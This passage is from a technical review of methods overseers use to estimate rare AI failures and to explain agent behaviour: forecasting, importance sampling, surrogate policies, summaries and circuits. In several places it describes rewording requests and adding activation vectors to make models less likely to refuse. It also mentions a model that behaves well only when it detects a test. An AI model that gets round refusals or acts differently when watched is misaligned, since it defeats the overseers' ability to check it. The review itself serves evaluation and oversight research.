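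Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. Someone who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries would probably see no failures.

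Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, or of a keyword in it, which can be calculated without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

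Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the worst query were within one order of magnitude. If this covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked for the keyword anywhere in the response. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though 100 responses are too few to measure probabilities far below 1%.

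For an overseer, the most important limitation is the assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get round the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

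Even when evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the evaluation set may lack a rare but dangerous kind of query. If that kind makes up one query in 10,000, a 900-query evaluation has a 91% chance of missing it, but a deployment with 90,000 queries will contain about nine. If the evaluation misses it, the line describes only the other queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed this problem and tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

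This result is less favourable than in the original experiments, where 34% of forecasts were underestimates and one model had written all the queries for a given substance from the same instruction. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random noise in the top scores usually pushes the fitted line's forecast upwards, which may have reduced the underestimates in those experiments. They argue that no forecaster can succeed if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They therefore fine-tune the model to make its worst scores easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in a password game and a gridworld. The method requires retraining the agent, so it can help a developer but not an overseer who has to take the agent as it is.

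### Making failures common enough to count

Measuring a rare failure rate directly takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on it. If the true rate is $p$, the relative standard error of an estimate from $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires around 100 observed failures. For a failure rate of one in a billion, Yang and colleagues put the number of runs needed at about $10^{11}$.

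*Importance sampling* lowers the cost by drawing runs from a source that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces response $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a modified, less safe model does. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a failure}]\right].$$

Suppose the modified model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and is 10,000 times as likely as the original model to produce each failing response. Each failure then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is $100 \times 10^{-4} / 1{,}000$, or one in 100,000. The original would probably have produced no failures in 1,000 runs.

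Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. Their method could also estimate the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues needed a lot of compute to measure.

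Yang and colleagues go further and train changes to the weights themselves. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. Each event was the appearance of a chosen token in text from a small model. They used this setup because they could compute the true probabilities accurately.

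Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety fine-tuning until failures are frequent, measure the failure rate, and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With around 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about $10^{-5}$.

Importance sampling can have its own coverage gap. If the modified model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, a batch of samples will usually omit that kind of failure, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error. Yang and colleagues warn that a finite batch can't prove that the method has covered failures that didn't appear in it. Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem with longer pieces of code, which fail in several ways that their amplified model did not always reproduce. Every method of this kind also needs a test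 to detect the failure, so it won't count a failure nobody thought to define.

For fitting a monitor, the failures themselves may be more useful than the estimated rate. An overseer can feed the modified model's failing transcripts to the original model and record its activations. A standard language model's activations depend only on the tokens it has received, so these are the activations it would have had if it had written the text itself. The weights $p(x)/q(x)$ indicate which failures the original model is more likely to produce. This would provide positive examples without waiting for a million traces, but the monitor would still lack examples of any kind of failure that the modified model doesn't produce.

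### Estimates from a model's internals

All of these methods need to produce failures in order to count them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with one that doesn't need to produce any. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be a model's top choice for the next one, using three small language models and inputs drawn at random from eight distributions, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton used about 4 billion runs per model and distribution to find the true probabilities, which ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, but each method could use only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling returns zero more than 99% of the time for a token with a true probability of $10^{-7}$.

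Two of their methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that would make the model choose the target token, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the vector of activations from which the model computes its final choice in each run. It splits each vector into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. Suppose the model chooses the token only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one run in 10,000, independently of the other. Among 65,536 runs, there will be six or seven unusual examples of each part but almost certainly no run with both. Of the 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 will produce the token, which gives the correct rate of $10^{-8}$.

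The search-based methods gave better estimates on average for all three models. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and a simple bell-curve fit did barely better than a constant guess. But Wu and Hilton point out that search can fail completely. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, no search will find an input that gives a particular hash. Anyone who knows how the model works can still estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

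Their comparison also favoured the methods that often returned zero, because it adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which an overseer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test without this adjustment. The search-based estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to treating the two parts of each vector as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

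Their own method moves through activation space in stages, estimating the chance of getting part of the way to the target, then the chance of getting further from there. It multiplies the results, so nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, give $10^{-9}$. The estimates were less biased but more scattered. They scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better when underestimates were penalised much more. An overseer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

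Internal estimates can also be made without samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a calculation that outperforms random sampling for wide, simple networks. However, these networks are untrained, and the agent behaviour that an overseer needs to check comes from training.

Wu and Hilton suggest that such estimates could also help with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. They propose choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on it. A state missing from the normal traces would then be rare instead of absent. The probabilities involved could be far below $10^{-9}$, and the published tests of their approach cover single-token outputs from models with at most four layers.

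## Simplified policies and summaries built from an agent's runs

An agent's policy has an action for every valid state, so an overseer who has a copy of the agent and can construct an unusual state can check what the agent would do in it without waiting for it to occur. People who build surrogate policies rely on this, but most of their methods pick states that help the surrogate perform the task, and the agent may fail in quite different ones.

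### How small mistakes compound

The simplest way to fit a surrogate is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a simpler model (the student) to predict the actions in recorded runs of the agent (the teacher). The student may predict very accurately in the states the teacher usually visits, but when it chooses the actions itself, one wrong move can take it to a state that the recorded runs don't include.

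Suppose the student picks the wrong action in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states on the teacher's path and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first mistake. By step $t$, the chance that it has gone wrong is at most $t\varepsilon$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon + \dots + T\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

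which grows with the square of the run's length. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 20 in a run of 200. A student that recovered immediately from every mistake would average only 0.1 and 0.2.

In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw a drop of this kind on a real robot. Their teacher, a small specialist controller that took over for the final stage of a peg-assembly task, had a 100% success rate. When they fine-tuned a large robot model on 10 of the specialist's runs and let it do the whole task alone, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. The large model's observations spread beyond the region where most of the specialist's lay. It had also copied the specialist's jittery movements, so drift may not explain the whole drop.

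The surrogate's mistakes compound when an overseer runs it by itself to forecast the agent's next hundred moves. If the agent stays in control and the surrogate only predicts its next action, the mistakes don't affect which states the agent reaches, so the error rate on ordinary states stays at $\varepsilon$.

### DAgger

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in 2011. It works in rounds:

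1. Run the teacher, record its action in each state it visits, and fit a first student.
2. Put the student in control and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the teacher's action in each of these states. The student's own actions still determine where the run goes, and the teacher only supplies the labels.
4. Add the new state-action pairs to the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
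5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keep the student that does best in validation.

If a student strays from the teacher's path, its successor learns how the teacher would have recovered from there.

DAgger also produces more data, which could by itself explain why it helps. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. Their robot arm has to push clutter aside until it can grasp a target object. The teacher knows where every object is, but the student loses sight of any object the arm hides. They trained one student on 26,373 labels from states the teacher visited and another on the same number from states that students visited. In 511 simulated test scenes, the first student succeeded 66.7% of the time and the second 87.8%.

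Increasing the teacher-state data to 111,555 labels raised success only to 78.8%, well below what the student-state data achieved with less than a quarter as many labels. Three rounds of DAgger, with the same total of 111,555 labels, reached 90.7%. All the students had the same number of training updates, and each figure is an average over three training runs. This is good evidence that the choice of states can matter more than the number of labels.

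However, the experiment tests imitation for control rather than explanation. Boyalakuntla and colleagues measured whether the student made the object graspable, and did not measure whether it correctly predicted the teacher's actions. Because the student was the one acting, its success depended on the states it visited. An overseer who wants to predict the teacher's failures instead needs labels from the states where the teacher fails.

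### Why DAgger can miss the agent's own failures

DAgger covers the states that the student visits, which may not include the states where the original agent fails. On the dry board from the introduction, the agent's fault is in row 1 and its traces never leave row 3. Suppose the first student is "always go straight". When it takes control, it also stays in row 3, where the agent's labels match its every move, so DAgger has nothing to correct. The surrogate has perfect fidelity on every state that the agent or the student visited, but nobody has checked the agent's action in row 1.

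When moves sometimes slip at random, a weak student can expose a fault in the agent sooner than the agent's own runs would. On the wet board, one move in a hundred slips downwards. The agent climbs back after a single slip and reaches row 1 with a move still to make in only about 4 runs in 10,000. The student that always goes straight stays in row 2 after its first slip, and any later slip takes it to row 1, so it gets there in about 10 runs in 10,000.

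But the advantage disappears as the student gets better at imitating the agent. Once the student has learned from the labels in row 2 to climb back, it reaches row 1 no more often than the agent does. A perfect student would visit exactly the agent's on-policy states. So DAgger gathers off-policy states mainly in its early rounds, and only those that the student's mistakes lead to.

DAgger also requires querying the agent in new states, so an overseer who has only a log of past behaviour can't carry out step 3.

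### VIPER

DAgger in its basic form treats all mistakes alike, although some lose far more reward than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a bound for DAgger under which the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the student's training error on states that students visited and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If the student can always recover with little loss, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can forfeit all the remaining reward, as when a balanced pole falls over, $u$ can be proportional to $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

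Their algorithm, VIPER, runs DAgger with decision trees but gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher from then on, and let $V(s)$ be the same quantity when the teacher also chooses the first action. The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the cost of the worst possible action in that state. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the collected states in proportion to this weight. For teachers that output only action probabilities, it uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound without the factor $u$ for a version of the method whose loss function is convex. The loss for decision trees isn't, so for them VIPER is a heuristic without that guarantee.

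An example from the paper shows why the weights matter. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and has 300 steps. The best policy is to walk left and turn down a side passage just before the end, which earns 300. Reaching the right-hand end earns between 299 and 300, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. A student that always goes left makes only one wrong move, at the side passage, but earns nothing. A student that always goes right makes 99 wrong moves but earns almost the maximum. A plain count of errors therefore ranks the first student higher, while VIPER's loss ranks the second higher.

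VIPER's ranking is right for someone who wants a good controller, but the student that goes right is a very poor description of the original agent, because it is wrong about nearly every move. The weights also come from the original agent's own value estimates. If those estimates don't reflect the danger in a situation, they may differ little between actions, and VIPER will give that situation little weight. And reweighting can't add states that no run has reached.

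### What the proofs about VIPER's trees cover

In Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. To reach a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Harder control problems still require large trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

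Small trees are easier to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted them mainly because software can check them exhaustively.

| Task | Nodes | What they verified about the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | For five random states, how far the measurements can change before the tree's action does |
| Toy Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | 31 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
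| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, using simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | The system settles back to balance from any state close enough to it, using approximate physics |

These are strong results for anyone who deploys the tree. Each check in Atari Pong took under 3 seconds. A leading tool for verifying neural networks, run on a separately trained network, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour.

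But a property verified on the tree may not hold for the original network. In toy Pong, the tree had played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network didn't have this flaw. Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether it had others, and its record of 50 perfect games is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. They fixed the tree's problem by either adding a node by hand or lengthening the paddle, and then proved that the repaired system never loses, so the proof applies only to the edited tree or to the game with a longer paddle.

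The proof would also hold for the network if it chose the same action as the tree in every state the tree reaches from the verified starting positions, because the two would then play identical games. There are infinitely many such states, so a fidelity score from sampled games can't show that the two agree in all of them.

The last row of the table is a clearer case. The original cart-pole network and the tree fitted to it both kept the pole up but didn't bring the system to rest, so neither was stable. To get a tree they could prove stable, Bastani and colleagues had to train it to imitate a classical controller that has its own stability guarantee, instead of the network.

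### Fidelity on traces and over the state space

In small environments, a builder can check a surrogate on a grid that covers the whole state space instead of only on recorded states. The two checks can give very different results, as they did for "always go straight" on the dry board.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used both kinds of measure, though on different tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They fitted the surrogates to 167,085 state-action pairs from 1,500 runs. The car's state is just a position and a speed, so they divided each into 100 steps and compared the surrogates with the network in all 10,000 combinations. Fidelity over this grid kept rising for ordinary decision trees up to a depth of 9, the deepest they tried. For "soft" trees,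 which choose branches by probability, it peaked at a depth of 5, and deeper ones appeared to overfit the network's traces.

In CarRacing, the state is an image of 96 by 96 pixels, so fidelity can't be measured on a grid of states. Dahlin and colleagues instead measured it on a random 10% of the recorded frames, which they had set aside. A tree of depth 20 scored above 99% on a set of three tracks, and a kernel machine, another type of surrogate, scored 100% with most settings.

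These scores are weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar states. Neighbouring frames of a race look almost the same, and a random split puts some in the fitting data and some in the test data. The car also started from the same point, at rest, in every run on a given track. Ten runs on each of the three tracks gave 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames, all multiples of ten, as ten identical runs would produce. If the runs were identical, most of the test frames also had exact copies in the fitting data. A fairer test would set aside whole runs with different starting points, or a whole track.

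However, grids give every state the same weight, including states the agent will never reach. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, Dahlin and colleagues found that a surrogate's fidelity over the grid often didn't match how well it performed, and they suggest that many grid states rarely occur in real runs. Every run starts with the cart within 0.05 of the centre and the pole within 0.05 radians of upright, which covers only about 0.5% of the grid's range of positions and angles.

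The grid also leaves out states that do occur. It covers speeds only between −0.05 and 0.05, but in the standard version of the task a single push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2. The grid also excludes a fast-falling pole, the situation an overseer would most want to check.

Grids also become impossible to enumerate as the number of variables grows. With ten steps per variable, CartPole's four variables give 10,000 states, and half-cheetah's 17 give $10^{17}$. For larger agents, an overseer has to sample states, and any fidelity score then depends on how they sampled.

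### Sampling beyond the recorded states

A compromise is to sample states near the recorded ones. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) do this for agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. They run the agent and cluster the states it visits. To create each state used for fitting, they add random noise to the centre of a randomly chosen cluster, then look up the agent's action there. They fit a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, and improve it with DAgger.

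The traces contain far more states from some regions, such as the area around the starting point, than from others. The clusters correct this imbalance because each is equally likely to be picked, so a region the agent passes through briefly can count as much as one where it spends most of its time. The noise then adds states the agent never visited.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues removed or changed these components one at a time in two tasks. The table shows the surrogate's reward as a percentage of the original agent's.

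| Version | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90% | 92% |
| Without DAgger | 72% | 92% |
| Only 5 clusters (normally 100 and 15) | 70% | 68% |
| One third as much noise | 89% | 90% |

Using fewer clusters worsened the surrogate's performance in both tasks, while removing DAgger worsened it only in Swimmer. Reducing the noise made almost no difference. These figures measure task performance, so they don't show whether the noise improved the surrogate's predictions in unusual states.

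The method is designed to stay close to the agent's usual behaviour. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rejected sampling the whole state space at random because it scales badly with the number of variables. They also use less noise in some of the harder tasks. With each variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in MountainCar and only 0.01 in half-cheetah. The noise therefore widens coverage least in half-cheetah, their largest state space, where the traces cover the smallest share.

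Their results also show that prediction error and performance are only loosely connected. In a task with two poles balanced end to end, ORCAID and a rule-learning method called Cubist had almost the same average error on test data, but ORCAID's surrogate earned 103% of the original agent's reward and Cubist's earned 69%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute this kind of mismatch to small deviations that build up over a run. An ordinary decision tree trained with the same sampling settings and DAgger earned 5%, so a surrogate can also fail because its form doesn't suit the task.

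Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, compared six ways of choosing states for a surrogate that is a short polynomial formula. The task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They sampled from:

- a grid over all values of the variables
- the same grid, restricted to physically possible combinations
- runs of the agent in a learned simulation of the environment
- those simulated runs with noise added
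- earlier recordings from the real environment
- those recordings with noise added

They tested each surrogate from 15 random starting positions. Simulated runs of the agent greatly improved performance without further use of the real environment, and adding a little noise did no harm. When the goal is control, this again favours states near the agent's usual path, but it doesn't show which sample would best reveal the agent's mistakes to an overseer.

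To show where a surrogate lacks data, Zolman and colleagues also fit 20 versions to different resamples of the data and measure how much their outputs vary in each state. In one task, the agent turns a cylinder to reduce its drag in a flowing fluid. They fitted the surrogate for this task mostly to states inside the agent's regular cycle. When the surrogate took control, the system drifted into states where the 20 versions' outputs varied widely, and the surrogate had trouble bringing it back. The surrogate cut drag by 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for the agent. Poor coverage only partly explains this gap, because the agent also switches abruptly between full power in one direction and the other, which a smooth polynomial can't reproduce.

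This kind of disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't mean a surrogate is right. If all 20 versions learned "always go straight" from the dry board, they would all agree about row 4 and all be wrong.

### Policy summaries

A surrogate gives an answer in every state, even if the answer is wrong. A policy summary covers only the moments it includes. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, ranks states by importance. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the original formula as

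$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions. If the agent takes the action it rates highest, this is the same quantity as VIPER's weight. States with a high score are often called critical states, because a wrong action there would be costly.

Suppose a driving agent on an open road rates its five possible actions at 10, 10, 9, 10 and 9. The moment's importance is 1, so a summary would probably leave it out. Behind a slow lorry, the agent rates "faster" at 2 and its best action at 10. That moment's importance is 8, so it would rank higher.

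Septon and colleagues ran each trained agent 2,000 times on a driving task and used HIGHLIGHTS to extract the most important states. For the video game Pacman, they used a variant that also avoids showing several similar states. In two user studies, they asked people to identify what different agents valued, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Some participants saw HIGHLIGHTS states and others saw states that the agent encountered often. HIGHLIGHTS helped people understand the Pacman agents. A separate explanation that broke the agent's expected reward into its components helped more. Neither study tested whether people could predict failures.

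HIGHLIGHTS is well suited to finding rare events in recorded runs, and can pick one frame out of thousands of runs that no person would have time to watch. On the wet board, 2,000 runs have about a 55% chance of including a visit to row 1 with a move still to make. If they do, and if the value estimates are accurate, that state will rank near the top, because a diagonal move from there still leads to the goal, which is worth 1, while going straight is worth 0.

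However, the estimates come from the same agent that goes straight in row 1. If the agent picks the action it rates highest, it must have overrated going straight or underrated the diagonal move. It may rate both at nearly 0, which makes the importance close to zero, so the summary leaves out the one moment that would have revealed the fault. The overseer could avoid this by using values from a more reliable source, such as the outcomes of test runs from that state.

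On the dry board, none of the saved traces includes row 1, so better values would not help, nor would any other selection formula or a summary long enough to include every recorded moment.

An overseer can see what happens in row 1 only if someone puts the agent there. They could use evolutionary search to find revealing starting states (see "Changing the state or the starting point"). They could also have a second policy take the agent off its usual path, which a user study has compared with showing critical states (see "Steering the agent to new states with an exploration policy").

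## Circuits, simplified networks and feature dictionaries

Surrogates and summaries describe what an agent does. An overseer might hope that an explanation of how the network works inside would also hold in unfamiliar states, because the network uses the same weights there. But nobody can understand a whole network at once, so researchers keep some parts and drop the rest, using a dataset both to choose the parts and to check the result.

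### Finding and scoring a circuit

Circuit research treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the edges are the connections between components. A circuit is a small set of edges that researchers believe performs one task. In the best-known task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

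Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect prompts for the task.
2. For each prompt, estimate how much the output would change if the signal on each edge were replaced.
3. Average these estimates over all the prompts and keep the edges that rank highest.
4. Replace the signals on all the other edges, often with signals from a different prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour survives on prompts set aside for testing.

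The result of step 4 is a *faithfulness* score,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every signal replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every signal replaced.

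An edge that matters only in prompts missing from the dataset will get a low average and drop out at step 3. Step 4 won't reveal the omission if the test prompts come from the same source as the dataset.

### Worst cases within the original task

Circuits can also fail on prompts from the task they were built for. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst. The first circuit identifies indirect objects, as in the Mary and John example. The second completes a range of years with an end year later than the start ("greater-than"), and the third names the next undescribed parameter of a Python function ("docstring").

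They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical. If the model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 1 in 7,000. Each figure in the table comes from a million pairs of prompts, each made up of a test prompt and a replacement prompt that supplies the signals outside the circuit.

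| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs | Mean, any pairs | Worst, any pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

In matched pairs, the replacement prompt shares details such as the place and the object with the test prompt. This is the fairer test, because the original researchers used such pairs to find the circuits. Even so, the worst case for the indirect-object circuit is 15 standard deviations above its mean. In one of the bad cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model continues with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob".

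These prompts all come from the task's own templates, so the failures are within the distribution, though rare. The circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic contexts activate other parts of the model. But four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model in all ten of its worst unmatched pairs.

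### Circuits on other versions of a task

Later work suggests that the problem is common, though not universal. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on related variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. They counted a transfer as a failure if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the measurement noise, so some of the failures may be small.

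Others were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways.

A more varied dataset helps with the cases it includes. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with box prompts, they found a circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found using only one type of prompt scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.60 on boxes, and close to zero or below on each other's task. But almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A high score can therefore come from several mechanisms joined together, and it gives little reason to expect the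 circuit to cover cases left out of the dataset.

The choice of prompts can change the circuit even when the task stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that resampling the same dataset or paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits substantially.

Some evidence suggests that circuits can transfer to other datasets. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that removing a circuit for answering from a supplied text greatly reduced accuracy on several other question-answering datasets. This is good evidence that the model needs those components on the other datasets, but other components may matter too, so the circuit may not be enough to predict the model's answers there.

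### Two kinds of guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackle the instability. They delete random examples from the dataset, find a circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times. With their usual settings for image models, they keep only components selected more than 95% of the time. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the resulting circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced one example. Larger datasets allow guarantees for up to 59 such changes.

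These circuits classified unfamiliar images well but rarely matched the full network's output. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy, ordinary circuits 60%, and the full network only 7%. The certified circuits and the network can therefore have agreed on at most 13% of the images on average. Such a circuit may capture what a crocodile looks like, but it is a very poor predictor of how the network will classify a difficult photograph of one. The test is also lenient, because each circuit represents one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile images.

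Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee agreement with the network itself. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a chosen distance of some reference images. Here $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. The proof covers inputs that nobody has recorded, which a test score can't do. But those inputs all lie close to known images, and Anani and colleagues point out that exact verification limits the method to small models and datasets.

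### Simplified networks

Researchers can also keep every component but simplify the numbers that pass through it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models simplified this way still match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket. An attention head does this by comparing a vector called a *query*, computed at the current position, with vectors called *keys* at earlier positions. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and simplified them either by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, or by grouping the vectors into clusters and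 replacing each one with its cluster's centre.

With 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

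A third simplification made the opposite error. It gave all of a head's attention to the best-matching position, a rule that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate. The gap therefore remained even when the simplification step didn't use the dataset.

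Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models that predicted the next character of code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

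They suggest two explanations. The vectors from the training sequences may not vary in the directions needed for new inputs, in which case more varied data would help. Or the necessary directions may be present but weak, so that a method that keeps only the strongest ones discards them. In that case, an overseer would need a better simplification method as well as better data.

### A neuron with several meanings

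To work out what a neuron or a dictionary feature represents, people often read the passages that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the answer can depend on the passages available. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated it were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

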